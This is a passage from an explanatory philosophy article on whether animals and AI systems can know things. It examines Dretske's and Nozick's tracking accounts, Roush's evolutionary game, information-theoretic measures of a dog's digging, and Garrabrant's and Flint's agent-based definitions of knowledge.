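# Whether animals and AI systems can know things: the argument from tracking and its critics

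## What it means to say that an animal or a machine knows something

People say that a dog knows where its bone is and that a chatbot knows where Kew Gardens is. Whether these remarks are literally true depends on what knowing requires. If it requires only getting the place right, both are often true. If it requires reasons that the knower could state and defend, the dog does not know, and the chatbot's case is hard to judge because a chatbot can produce reasons for almost any claim. A view between these two requires that the knower would behave differently if the fact were different. Philosophers call this relation to a fact tracking, and they disagree about whether it amounts to knowledge and which animals and machines have it.

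### Knowing that, knowing where and knowing how

Knowledge of a fact has the form "S knows that p", where S is the knower and p is a proposition, something true or false. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, starts from a remark of this form: "a language model knows that Paris is the capital of France". The remarks about the bone and the garden have a different form, because they are about knowing where. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge*, most epistemologists think the difference is superficial. Someone who knows whether it is 2 p.m., for instance, knows either that it is or that it isn't, depending on the actual time. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews attributes to the philosopher Jason Stanley the general claim that knowing where, who or how is always knowing that something is so.

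To say that the dog knows where its bone is would then mean that it knows, of some place, that the bone is there. The dog has no word for the flower bed. It might represent the place by its distance from the fence, by its smell, or only as where to go when it wants the bone. A belief's content is what the belief is about and how it presents that thing, so restating "knows where" as "knows that" leaves the content of the dog's belief open.

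Knowing how to do something may be yet another kind of knowledge. Gilbert Ryle gave a regress argument for this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Suppose that acting intelligently always required first considering a proposition about how to act. People can consider a proposition well or badly, so considering it intelligently would require first considering another proposition, and nobody would ever get started. Carl Ginet replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, that people use what they know without considering it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically.

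Intellectualists, who think that knowing how is a form of knowing that, face a harder case in the learner who watches a swimmer, hears from an instructor that this is a way to swim, and believes it, but still cannot swim. They answer that the learner does not yet grasp the fact in the practical way that swimming requires. Critics find this "practical way" obscure. The dog's digging is the kind of skill in dispute, and perhaps a chatbot's command of grammar is too. But a dog can dig skillfully in the wrong place, and neither skill settles whether the dog or the chatbot knows where the thing is.

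### Truth, belief and justification

Much of the twentieth-century work on knowing that p began by criticising one answer:

S knows that p if and only if

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p; and
3. S is justified in believing that p.

Each condition is supposed to be necessary, and the three together are supposed to be sufficient. This is usually called the traditional analysis, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), mainly its critics spelled it out.

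The truth condition is the least disputed. If a fox has taken the bone from the flower bed, the dog does not know that the bone is there, even if it believes so. The belief condition requires outright belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to finding one answer more likely than the others. Some philosophers reject this condition because people sometimes know things that they think they are guessing. The third condition, justification, is meant to exclude luck. Someone who believes for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if they turn out to be right. Justification in this sense does not require the believer to have defended the belief. Most people have never tried to justify their belief that five plus five equals ten, and probably would not know how.

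What a dog would need in order to have a justified belief depends on what justification is, which philosophers dispute. Internalists think justification depends wholly on the subject's inner states, such as experiences or evidence. Externalists let other facts count, for instance whether the process behind the belief tends to produce true ones. A dog's sense of smell could meet that condition even if the dog had no beliefs about its sense of smell. Some externalists drop the word "justified" altogether and hold that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, a view called reliabilism about knowledge. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* quotes one of them, Fred Dretske, who wanted to allow that "a frog, rat, ape, or my dog" could know things. Dretske asked what a justification would add if an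 animal inherits a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs and acts on those beliefs.

"Know" may also have a weak sense that requires only true belief. In John Hawthorne's example, someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and it seems right just to count the students who answer "Vienna". A chatbot would do well by that standard, if its answers express beliefs at all. But most people who accept the weak sense think that there is also a stronger one, and that epistemology is mainly about the stronger one.

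Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that the three conditions together are still too weak. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and, without realising it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he is justified in believing it, but he does not know it. The claim that he is justified depends on two assumptions that Gettier makes explicit: a person can be justified in believing something false, and justification carries over when a person correctly deduces one thing from another.

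Adding that the belief must not rest on a false premise does not solve the problem, because a belief can be true by luck even when it seems to involve no inference. James sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, but a real dog is lying out of view a few feet from the robot. James's belief that there is a dog in the field is true and reasonable, and it arguably comes straight from looking. It is still true by luck, because the real dog has nothing to do with why he holds it.

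### What would have happened otherwise

Philosophers therefore looked for a condition that ties the belief to the fact. One way to state this condition is with a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone glances at a stopped clock that reads one o'clock and correctly believes that it is one, because it happens to be one at that moment. If it had been half past one, the same glance would have produced the same belief. Robert Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge uses counterfactual conditions.

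It is not obvious how to decide whether a counterfactual is true, since the situation it describes usually never came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out the most influential rule, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970. Take every possible situation (a "possible world", in the technical literature) in which the if-clause is true. Keep only the ones most like the actual situation. The counterfactual is true if the main clause holds in all of those. Writing A > C for "if A were the case, C would be the case", and assuming that there are closest worlds to be found:

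A > C is true if and only if all the closest A-worlds are C-worlds.

When people consider what would happen if someone dropped a glass, they imagine it falling on the actual floor, not a wizard making it unbreakable on the way down.

Under this rule, adding detail to the if-clause can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. This match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. Suppose, similarly, that the dog buried its bone in the flower bed on Monday. "If the bone were by the shed, the dog would dig by the shed" sounds true, because we naturally imagine that the dog buried it there. "If a neighbour had moved the bone to the shed overnight, the dog would dig by the shed" sounds false, at least if the dog cannot smell the bone from where it stands. Whether the digging depends on the bone's location is therefore determined by which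 of the two situations counts as nearer.

Overall resemblance is a poor guide to the nearness of possible worlds. Kit Fine pointed out in 1975 that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button there would presumably have been a war, even though a world in which the button short-circuits resembles the actual one far more than a world in ruins does. Lewis replied by ranking the kinds of similarity. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by keeping as much of history as possible exactly as it was, while rough resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. In the bone example, this ranking seems to favour the possibility involving the neighbour, which leaves Monday's events unchanged, and so it gives the less natural verdict about the dog. Lewis thought the vagueness of similarity was no defect, because counterfactuals are equally vague. Others have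 tried to replace similarity with objective chances or explicit causal models.

### Language models and agents

The chatbot that supplies the address of Kew Gardens is built on a language model. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how one works. It is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the earlier ones. After "To be or not to", it might rate "be" the highest. To write, it adds a probable token, feeds the longer text back into itself and repeats. In pretraining, developers adjust the connections so that the network gets better at predicting a huge body of text, often trillions of words long. The pretrained network continues text plausibly but does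 not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers make it usable as a chatbot by training it further on examples of good replies and on people's rankings of its answers.

A plain chatbot takes in text and produces text. An AI agent, as the term is now used, is a larger system that connects a language model to tools, so that it can run a search, open a file, change it, check the result and choose its next step. Its environment may be just a folder of documents. If someone renames a document during a task, the agent can detect the change and adjust, whereas a plain chatbot gets that information only if someone types it in.

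### Asking the subject and changing the object

We can test whether someone knows where an object is by asking them, or by moving the object and seeing whether their behaviour changes with its location. In human adults the two tests mostly give the same result, and asking is much easier.

A dog cannot understand the question or put an answer into words, so researchers who study animal minds work from behaviour, and their conclusions depend heavily on the design of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) discusses the mirror test, in which experimenters put a mark on an animal's forehead and watch whether it uses a mirror to investigate the mark. Dogs fail this test, but in a version that uses smell, they spend less time sniffing their own urine than that of other dogs, which suggests that they recognise it. Gorillas may fail because they avoid eye contact,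 which they treat as a threat. An animal may therefore fail because the test relies on the wrong sense or because the animal has a motive to avoid the task. Success can also mislead, because fairly simple mechanisms sometimes produce behaviour that looks clever.

Language models, unlike animals, are easy to question, but their correct answers are weak evidence of knowledge. Developers have trained them to produce the kind of text that people write, and people who know where Kew Gardens is write that it is in London. Millière and Buckner point out that a model may answer correctly because its training text included the test questions or very similar ones, or because it relies on surface patterns that happen to go with correct answers. Models that solve advanced mathematics problems have failed variations of the trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. But a wrong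 answer does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because something unrelated to that ability may have interfered.

Asking a model how confident it is does not help much, because it generates text partly by chance and the figure it reports can vary. Asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree gives a result that depends on settings the user controls. The model also assigns probabilities to tokens, but these are probabilities of pieces of text, and it is unclear how to derive from them a degree of confidence in what the text means. None of this shows that the model lacks knowledge. Millière and Buckner also warn that training a model to predict tokens does not mean that predicting tokens is all it does.

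Experimenters can run a version of the second test on a language model by changing its input. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model that follows the grammar should rate "are" above "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. In many such experiments, modern models have been sensitive to sentence structure. But these experiments change only a sentence, and experimenters cannot change a fact such as the location of Kew Gardens to see whether the model's answer changes too.

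### The main positions

- On the tracking view, a knower's state would differ if the fact were different and persist if the fact persisted, and behaviour can reveal this without any words.
- Some philosophers go further and treat knowing a fact as itself an ability, so that what an agent could do settles what it knows.
- Reliabilists ask for a true belief from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, and Hilary Kornblith, in a similar spirit, treats knowledge as a natural phenomenon that people share with other animals.
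- Defenders of the justification condition hold that a true belief is not knowledge unless the believer has adequate support for it.
- Those who tie knowledge to language and reasons often follow Wilfrid Sellars, who argued that even seeing that something is white draws on concepts.
- Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that people are right to say, literally, that chatbots answer questions, and that the beliefs which answering presupposes come with it.
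- Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, an inner structure that helps to cause and explain what they produce.
- Some cognitive scientists credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which consists in reliable success with an instrument, such as predicting the next word.
- Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject that proposal, partly because it treats language models as agents when they are only models.

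## The tracking argument

The tracking view treats knowing as a way of depending on a fact. An argument from that view to the conclusion that a knower need not be able to speak runs as follows, for a subject S and a proposition p:

1. S knows that p if and only if p is true and S is in a state of taking p to be so that depends on p. S would not be in the state if p were false, and would still be in it if p were true in slightly different circumstances.
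2. A state that guides behaviour suited to p is a state of taking p to be so.
3. Some animals that cannot speak are in states that guide behaviour suited to p and that depend on p in this way.
4. So these animals know that p.
5. When a person says that p, the remark is one more piece of behaviour that such a state guides.
6. So speech is only one way for the dependence to show, and an animal's inability to speak is no reason to deny that it knows.

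Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick developed the idea that knowing a fact means being in a state that depends on it, and Dretske argued that animals have such knowledge. But both wrote their conditions for beliefs. The tracking argument relies heavily on the claim that the state need not be a belief if it guides suitable behaviour, which goes further than either definition.

### Dretske's conclusive reasons

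In a 1971 paper Dretske proposed that knowledge requires a conclusive reason, which is a reason that would not obtain unless the belief were true. Adams, Barker and Clarke (2017), in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, who defend a close relative of this view, quote his conditions. In slightly simplified form, S knows that P if and only if, for some reason R,

- (A) R would not be the case unless P were the case;
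- (B) S believes that P, without doubt or reservation, on the basis of R; and
- (C) S knows that R is the case, or R is an experience that S is having.

Condition C uses the word "knows", so the definition looks circular. Dretske answered by applying the same three conditions to R, then to S's reason for believing R, and so on until the chain ends in an experience.

Graham and Pedersen (2020) explain in *Dretske & McDowell on perceptual knowledge, conclusive reasons, and epistemological disjunctivism* that by a "conclusive" reason, Dretske meant one that rules out error given the laws of nature and the actual circumstances. This is a weaker requirement than proof. If a driver believes there is fuel in the tank because a working gauge indicates it, the driver has a conclusive reason, even though a broken gauge could show the same reading. Whether the driver knows therefore depends partly on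 the gauge's wiring, which the driver may never have thought about.

The driver also does not have to be able to state the reason. Dretske held that someone can have a reason without being able to give it to anyone else, and that a perceptual experience can be a reason. A dog's reason could therefore be a smell, provided that the dog has experiences and would not be having this one unless the bone were there.

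Two of Dretske's cases show why he wanted such a strong link. Someone draws a ball from an urn of 99 pink balls and one green one, and believes without looking that the ball is pink. The belief is reasonable and very probably true, but it is not knowledge, because the person would have had the same reason for it if the ball had been green. Someone who peeks and sees a pink ball has a reason they would not have had if the ball had been green.

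In the other case, S sees lava on the ground and correctly infers that mountain M has erupted. But if M had not erupted, the neighbouring mountain N would have, and its lava would have looked the same to S in every relevant way. M's eruption caused the lava, and the lava led S to the belief, yet S does not know that M erupted. Dretske therefore holds that a causal chain from the fact to the belief is not enough for knowledge, since S would have believed the same thing if M had not erupted.

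### Nozick's four conditions

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of his 1981 account, leaves out the reasons and connects the belief directly to the fact. Write B(p) for "S believes that p" and, as before, A > C for "if A were the case, C would be the case". Then S knows that p if and only if

1. p (it is true that p);
2. B(p) (S believes that p);
3. not-p > not-B(p) (if p were false, S would not believe that p); and
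4. p > B(p) (if p were true, S would believe that p).

The third condition is usually called sensitivity, and the fourth adherence. A true belief tracks the truth if it meets both conditions, and Nozick defines knowledge as belief that tracks the truth.

The sensitivity condition rules out knowledge in cases like Gettier's. Nozick imagines two other people in his office. He has a lot of evidence that one of them owns a Ford, and he concludes that someone in the office does. That person does not own one, but the other, a stranger, does. If nobody in the office had owned a Ford, Nozick would still have believed that somebody did, based on the same misleading evidence. So his belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge because it is not sensitive.

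Adherence is included because of the following example. A person floats in a tank, unaware of his surroundings, while operators stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. The belief is true, and his being in the tank is part of its cause. It is also sensitive, because if he were not in the tank, nobody would be giving him the belief. But the operators could just as well have made him believe that he was somewhere else. In those nearby situations he is in the tank but does not believe it, so adherence fails.

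Adherence would add nothing under Stalnaker and Lewis's rule for counterfactuals. If p is true, the world most similar to the actual world in which p is true is the actual world, and S already believes that p there, by condition 2. Nozick therefore rejects the idea that a counterfactual is true whenever both of its halves are. For example, if a source emits a photon and the photon goes left, it does not follow that the photon would go left if the source emitted it. Adherence has to hold in possible worlds close to the actual one as well, but Baumann points out in *Nozick's defense of closure* that Nozick says very little about what makes a world close or remote.

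For a dog looking for a bone, sensitivity roughly means avoiding false alarms and adherence means avoiding misses. A dog that never digs where there is no bone, but finds its bone only when the wind carries the scent to it, does well on sensitivity and badly on adherence.

The four conditions need one more amendment. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he comes to visit. If he had been ill or dead, other people would have told her that he was well, to spare her feelings, and she would have believed them. Her belief fails the sensitivity condition, although she is looking straight at him. Nozick's remedy is to hold fixed the method, M, by which she formed the belief. In Baumann's formulation, p must still be true and S's belief must come from M, while the last two conditions become

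3. if p were false and S used M to find out about p, M would not lead S to believe it; and
4. if p were true and S used M to find out about p, M would lead S to believe it.

The grandmother's method is looking. If her grandson were ill and she looked at him, she would not conclude that he was well, so what her relatives would have told her no longer matters. The same amendment helps with a dog that smells its bone under the soil. If the bone were gone, the dog's owner would have pointed at the spot as a joke, and the dog would have dug there anyway. But the dog's method is smelling, so what it would have done in response to the pointing doesn't matter.

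However, it is hard to say what counts as the same method. The dog may fail the tracking test if its method is "using its nose", because it sometimes gets smells wrong, but it may pass if the method is "smelling this kind of bone from a foot away in damp weather". Baumann thinks this difficulty probably has no solution, because defenders of Nozick can describe the method so that the subject knows, critics can describe it so that the subject does not, and neither side has an argument for its own description. Experiments with animals help a little, since an experimenter can block the smell and find out whether the dog was using it, but they do not settle how narrowly to describe the smelling.

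### Evolution and the value of tracking

Nozick defines knowledge for "a person", and his examples are people. But none of his four conditions refers to language, so they can be applied to animals unchanged if we assume that animals have beliefs.

Nozick's remarks on evolution come mainly from later books and concern other problems. According to the *Summary of Chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, he suggested in that 1993 book that evolution has built into us the assumptions that the external world and other minds exist. In *Invariances* (2001), the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* reports, he proposed giving up necessary truths, largely because he could not explain in evolutionary terms how we might know any. Neither idea gives the tracking argument much support. An assumption built in by evolution may well be true, but the individual would presumably hold it even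 if it were false, so it would not meet the sensitivity condition.

Roush, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Survival*, gives a more direct link between evolution and tracking. She describes a game in which Nature makes p true or false and the subject either believes p or doesn't. In her first example, when p is true, the subject gets 2 points for believing it and −3 for not believing it. When p is false, the subject gets 3 points for not believing it and −1 for believing it. In a single round, a lucky guess scores as well as knowledge. But the truth of p can change, as when a tiger leaves and later returns. Over one round in which p is true and one in which it is false, a subject that believes p only when it is true scores 5 points, one that always believes p scores 1, and one that never believes p scores 0.

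Roush states the tracking conditions with conditional probabilities instead of counterfactuals. She shows that in the repeated game only these conditions guarantee an evolutionarily stable strategy, a rule of response that no rare alternative can displace once a population follows it. The players do not need to be conscious of their rules. The result assumes that players benefit from being right about p, and that signals from the world differ depending on whether p is true. Where both assumptions hold, selection should favour animals that track. The game does not show whether such animals thereby know anything, because Roush assumes from the start that knowledge is tracking.

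### Fido and Kitty

Dretske argues that animals can know things in *Two Conceptions of Knowledge* (1991). He recommends that the theory of knowledge start at the bottom, with animals, where irrelevant details do not obscure what knowledge is. Fido digs near the bush because he remembers burying his bone there, and Kitty waits at a hole because she knows that the mouse went into it. Dretske concludes that if Fido and Kitty lack language, a large stock of concepts and an understanding of what it takes to know something, then knowing does not require these things.

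Dretske argues that Fido has exactly the same kind of knowledge as a cosmologist, and that people who think otherwise confuse what someone knows with what it is to know it. Fido cannot know the age of the universe, but that is a difference in subject matter. It does not show that his knowledge is of a lesser kind, just as a child's ignorance of meteorology does not show that the child doesn't really know it is raining.

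This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the simplicity of what dogs think about, but not to someone who thinks even knowing where a bone is requires a grasp of reasons, because that person denies the premise that dogs know things. Dretske supports this premise by appealing to how we explain what animals do, though his examples are less decisive than they look. If a fox had taken the bone during the night, Fido would probably still have dug near the bush. His belief that the bone is there seems to explain the digging, whether or not that belief is knowledge.

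Adams and his co-authors offer a principle on which knowledge could explain more about action than belief does. If someone acts on a belief that amounts to knowledge, they act because of the fact itself. Sophia drives from Athens to Larissa on the A1 because she believes, based on a mapping service, that it is the route. Since she knows this, she takes the A1 because it is the route. Suppose she also believes that she will lose a lottery, only because the odds are so long, and therefore buys a cheap car. She does lose, but she did not buy the cheap car because she would lose. Similarly, if Fido knows where the bone is, he digs near the bush because the bone is there and not only because he believes it is. However, the principle does not imply that whatever acts because of a fact knows the fact, and the tracking argument needs something closer to that.

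### From belief to behaviour

The tracking argument gets there by changing what has to depend on the fact. Write G(p) for "S is in a state that guides behaviour suited to p", and put it in place of B(p):

1. p;
2. G(p);
3. not-p > not-G(p); and
4. p > G(p).

The structure is the same and p must still be true, but the third condition is now behavioural sensitivity. If the bone were not near the bush, Fido would not be in a state that sends him to dig there. An experimenter can test this without asking Fido anything or first deciding whether he has beliefs.

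The two versions can give different results for the same case. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain is in a state that guides behaviour suited to rain, but does not believe that it will rain. Conversely, a person may believe that water is the ash of hydrogen and never act on it except by saying so. If saying so counts as behaviour, as it does in the tracking argument, then the belief does guide behaviour. The umbrella case is more awkward because it suggests that guiding suitable behaviour is not enough for taking something to be so.

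Replacing belief in this way also assumes that S's aims are fixed. Digging near the bush suits the bone's being there only if Fido wants the bone. If he is full, he may lie on the porch and still know where it is, and if he wants to mislead another dog, he may dig somewhere else. "Guides" must therefore mean something like "would guide, if S wanted the thing and nothing got in the way". The replacement also assumes that we can say which proposition the behaviour suits. Digging near the bush suits the proposition that the bone is there, but it also suits the proposition that something else worth digging up is there.

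The largest assumption is that belief matters to knowledge only because it guides behaviour. Dretske himself did not accept this. His *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) describes a belief as an inner structure that has acquired, through learning, the role of carrying a certain kind of information. A dog that has learned where to look might have such structures. A fuel gauge carries information without having learned anything, and Dretske says that television sets process information but are not sources of meaning. If guiding behaviour were enough, the argument would have to explain why a thermostat does not know the temperature of a room.

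Another restriction would require the state to belong to the whole animal. The philosopher Robinson, who objects to identifying beliefs with brain states, treats beliefs as properties of whole subjects, typically people but also some other animals. On this view, Fido himself, rather than a part of his brain that controls his paws, believes that the bone is near the bush.

Roush's mathematical result gives no support to the claim that a move such as digging left amounts to believing something. In her game, believing p and not believing it are just two moves, and she introduces the idea with a player who chooses between watching football and self-reflection. The result would also hold for digging left and digging right if those moves had suitable payoffs. A defender of the tracking argument can avoid the claim by keeping the word "believes" and arguing separately that dogs have beliefs. But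 then the dog's behaviour has to be evidence both that the dog has a belief about the bone and that the belief tracks the bone's location.

### A dog that is right nine times in ten

Real animals make mistakes, and it is not obvious how many mistakes knowledge allows. Suppose that someone buries a bone on the left or the right side of a yard, with equal chance, and that a dog digs on the correct side 90% of the time, whichever side that is. Information theory measures how much the dog's choice reveals. Before the dog digs, an observer faces two equally likely possibilities, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After seeing the dog's choice, the observer's remaining uncertainty is

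−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

So the choice carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of the 1 bit at issue.

This is a better measure of dependence than the success rate. In a yard where the bone is on the left 90% of the time, a dog that always digs on the left is also right nine times in ten. But its choice carries 0 bits of information about the bone's location, because it would have dug on the left wherever the bone was.

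Dretske's 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, sets a much stricter standard. It defines knowledge as belief that information produces, and it defines information as follows. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. If the first dog digs on the left, the probability that the bone is on the left is 0.9. Its choice therefore does not carry the information that the bone is on the left, even though it carries more than half a bit.

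In the *Précis*, Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that s is both. Second, information could be lost along a chain. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A less than 0.9 probable, even though each link meets the threshold. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know, without looking, that the ball is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

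The bag example is a weaker objection to the 90% dog than it seems. The person drawing the ball is like the dog that always digs on the left, because the mixture in the bag would have been the same if the ball had been white, whereas the 90% dog's choice does depend on where the bone is. This difference does not solve the other two problems. If the dog has to find one bone in each of two such yards, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 81% of the time.

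A defender can do better by asking where the 10% of errors come from. Suppose that on 80% of days the dog smells the bone and goes straight to it, and on the other 20% the wind is wrong and it guesses. Half of the guesses are correct, so the dog is right on 80% + 10% = 90% of days. When it smells the bone, the smell would not be there unless the bone were, so the probability that the dog is right is 1. The dog then knows where the bone is on 80% of days, is lucky on 10% and is wrong on 10%. An observer who sees only the digging still gets 0.53 bits of information about where the bone is. But if the dog's inner state when it smells the bone differs from its state when it guesses, that state carries 0.8 bits.

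This reply fits Dretske's own theory. He stresses that quantities such as 0.53 bits are averages over many signals, and that an average cannot show what information a particular signal carries. If the reply is correct, the dog's errors should all fall on days when the wind is wrong.

The reply depends on treating the wind as part of the circumstances. Dretske needs something like this anyway, because very few probabilities are 1 if every conceivable mishap counts. His solution is to count only relevant alternatives. But a defender could call the circumstances abnormal whenever the dog gets it wrong, and then no animal could fail. To prevent this, we must be able to identify the wind without first looking at where the dog dug.

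None of this helps a dog whose nose is equally unreliable every day. It fails Dretske's conditions and, at least if its errors are a matter of chance, Nozick's too. If the bone were on the other side, the dog would probably dig there, but it is not true that it would. A defender who wants to credit this dog with knowledge could use probabilities, as Roush does, or adopt the reliabilist's more lenient standard. If the threshold is then 90%, the dog can know where each of two bones is without knowing where both are.

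## Defining knowledge by what an agent could do

The behavioural version of tracking depends on what the dog wants, because a full dog may lie on the porch all day and still know where its bone is. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposed a definition that avoids this problem by considering what an agent could do rather than what it does. The definition doesn't mention beliefs or aims, so it applies to anything that acts.

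### Garrabrant's definition

Let E be the set of environments an agent might face and A the set of its possible actions. A policy is a function from E to A, which fixes what the agent does in each environment. Let P be the set of policies the agent could carry out. A fact, such as which side of the yard the bone is on, is a function φ that gives each environment a value, here "left" or "right".

We can build a new policy by choosing one policy from P for each value of the fact and switching between them. If c(f) is the policy chosen for the value f, the new policy p is

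p(e) = c(φ(e))(e).

This works like an if-statement in a computer program: if the bone is on the left, follow one policy, and if it is on the right, follow another. The agent knows the fact if and only if every policy built this way is in P. In mathematical terms, P is closed under conditionals on the fact.

With two places and two actions, there are four policies:

| Policy | Bone on the left | Bone on the right |
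|---|---|---|
| Always left | digs left | digs left |
| Always right | digs right | digs right |
| Dig at the bone | digs left | digs right |
| Dig away from the bone | digs right | digs left |

A dog that cannot tell whether the bone is on the left or the right can follow only two policies, "always dig left" and "always dig right". Switching between them to match the bone's location would amount to a third policy, "dig at the bone". The dog cannot follow that policy, so it does not know where the bone is. A dog that does know, and can dig on either side, can follow all four policies, including "dig on the side without the bone".

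A dog might be capable of the first three policies, following its nose to the bone or ignoring its nose and sticking to one side, but not of the fourth, using the smell to avoid the bone. Its set of policies would then not be closed, so by this definition it would not know where the bone is, even if it found the bone every time it followed its nose. We could reply that the dog could avoid the bone if it wanted to, but then a lot depends on the word "could", which Garrabrant admits to finding confusing. It also seems that an agent could lose knowledge just by committing never to follow some policy.

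The definition also has the odd result that no agent with a choice of actions knows what it will do. Suppose a dog could always dig left or always dig right, and the fact in question is which side it digs on. One of the conditional policies is then "if you dig left, dig right, and otherwise dig left". Nothing can carry out that policy, so the dog does not know which side it will dig on.

Under this definition, an agent with only one possible action knows everything. It has only one policy, so its set of policies is closed under conditionals on any fact. For example, a stone that can only stay put would know the age of the universe. A reader of Garrabrant's proposal suggested also requiring that, for any two values of the fact, the agent have some policy that leads to different actions in an environment with one value and an environment with the other. This requirement excludes the stone and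 a dog that can only dig on the left.

The repair does not help when extra abilities remove knowledge. Suppose the bone is on the left or the right, and near the fence or far from it. A dog that has time to check only the side can respond to the side in any way it likes, so it knows the side. A more versatile dog can check either the side or the distance, but not both. It can do everything the first dog can, but it cannot carry out "if the bone is on the left, act based on the distance", so by Garrabrant's definition it does not know the side.

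Garrabrant allows for partial knowledge. The dog that is right nine times in ten does not know where the bone is, but it may know a proxy cue, a signal that usually goes with the bone's location, such as where the smell is strongest. It can then dig where the bone is in most environments.

### Moving the agent at the last moment

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, wanted a definition that could be applied to a machine without trusting any of the machine's own statements, for example to find out whether a robot vacuum cleaner has built a model of human psychology. Measuring information in bits is not enough. Light that bounces off people onto a rock leaves traces of human affairs in the rock, and a video camera may record more than a person remembers, but neither the rock nor the camera can do much with this information.

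*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a later post in Flint's sequence, therefore tries to define knowledge by what a system does. In its example, a computer has to send a message to a satellite and has only enough power for one attempt. At first, it would do about equally well wherever the satellite was. As it picks up signals and estimates the satellite's position, it commits more and more to one location, and would do badly if the satellite were anywhere else. Gaining knowledge thus makes the computer less robust to changes in its environment.

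This suggests a test. Put an agent in environment e, and just before it acts, move it to a similar environment e′. Compare how well it does there with how well it would have done if it had started there. If V stands for performance, the agent's knowledge of e is the average, over many such environments e′, of

V(e′ from the start) − V(e′ after a move from e).

Three go-karts are approaching a right turn, which we swap for a left turn at the last moment. The first uses a camera to estimate the shape of the turn and plan for it. It takes the left turn worse than it would have if the turn had been a left all along, so it had some knowledge of the right turn. The second drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. The swap doesn't affect how well it takes the turn, so it had no knowledge of the turn. The third drives the same way but records everything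 its sensors detect. It has plenty of information about the course, but it had no knowledge of the turn either, because the swap doesn't affect how well it drives.

Flint's own counterexample is a ship that sinks after its crew has accurately mapped a coastline but before anyone uses the map. No action depends on the map, so by this test there is no knowledge, although anyone who boarded the ship could have seen knowledge accumulating. A commenter objected that the same reasoning applies to the go-kart's recordings, which somebody could also retrieve. The commenter suggested that the two differ in how much work they take to use, since a navigator can steer by a map straight away but someone would have to work out the shape of the course from the recordings. Flint likewise wanted "knowledge" to mean information that is ready for action. That may well be the right distinction for the vacuum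 cleaner, but the test as it stands cannot make it, because it depends only on what an agent goes on to do.

### The secretly moved bone

Suppose Fido watches someone bury his bone near the bush, and a neighbour secretly moves it to the shed overnight. In the morning Fido digs near the bush. He no longer knows where the bone is, but we would expect this mistake from a dog that knew the evening before, so by Flint's test it is evidence that he knew then.

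Behavioural sensitivity seems to give the opposite result. If we imagine that the neighbour has removed the bone, Fido would still be in a state that would lead him to dig near the bush, so he fails the condition. He fails it even on nights when the neighbour stays at home, so he would never know where a buried bone is unless he could smell it from where he stood.

The two tests change the world at different times. We can see this by comparing Fido with a dog, Rex, that always digs near the bush out of habit:

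| Dog | Bone buried by the shed in the first place | Bone moved secretly to the shed later |
|---|---|---|
| Fido, who remembers the burial | digs by the shed | digs near the bush |
| Rex, who always digs near the bush | digs near the bush | digs near the bush |

Only the earlier change separates a dog that knows from one that doesn't, so the counterfactual in the sensitivity condition should change the bone's location before the dog learns where it is. The later change is useful for finding out what a dog relies on, much as biologists move ants that are on their way home. A dog that follows its nose would go to the shed after either change, and would make a mistake only if we moved the bone between its last sniff and its first dig.

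A commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a model from economics that supports this choice. In the model, agents pick an action for every possible state of the world, but must do the same thing in states they cannot tell apart. A medieval smith who cannot distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them alike. Fido cannot tell the morning after the neighbour's visit from any other morning. Requiring him to dig in the right place on both would rule out nearly all knowledge of things the knower is not currently perceiving.

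Later changes still matter, however. If the neighbour moves the bone most nights and happened to be ill last night, where Fido dug would still have depended on where the bone was buried. But he is lucky that the bone is still there, and it is doubtful that he knows where it is. A defender of tracking therefore needs to add the condition that the bone could not easily have been moved since Fido learned where it was. The same condition matters for a language model asked about something that may have changed since its training ended.

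### Acting as if something were true

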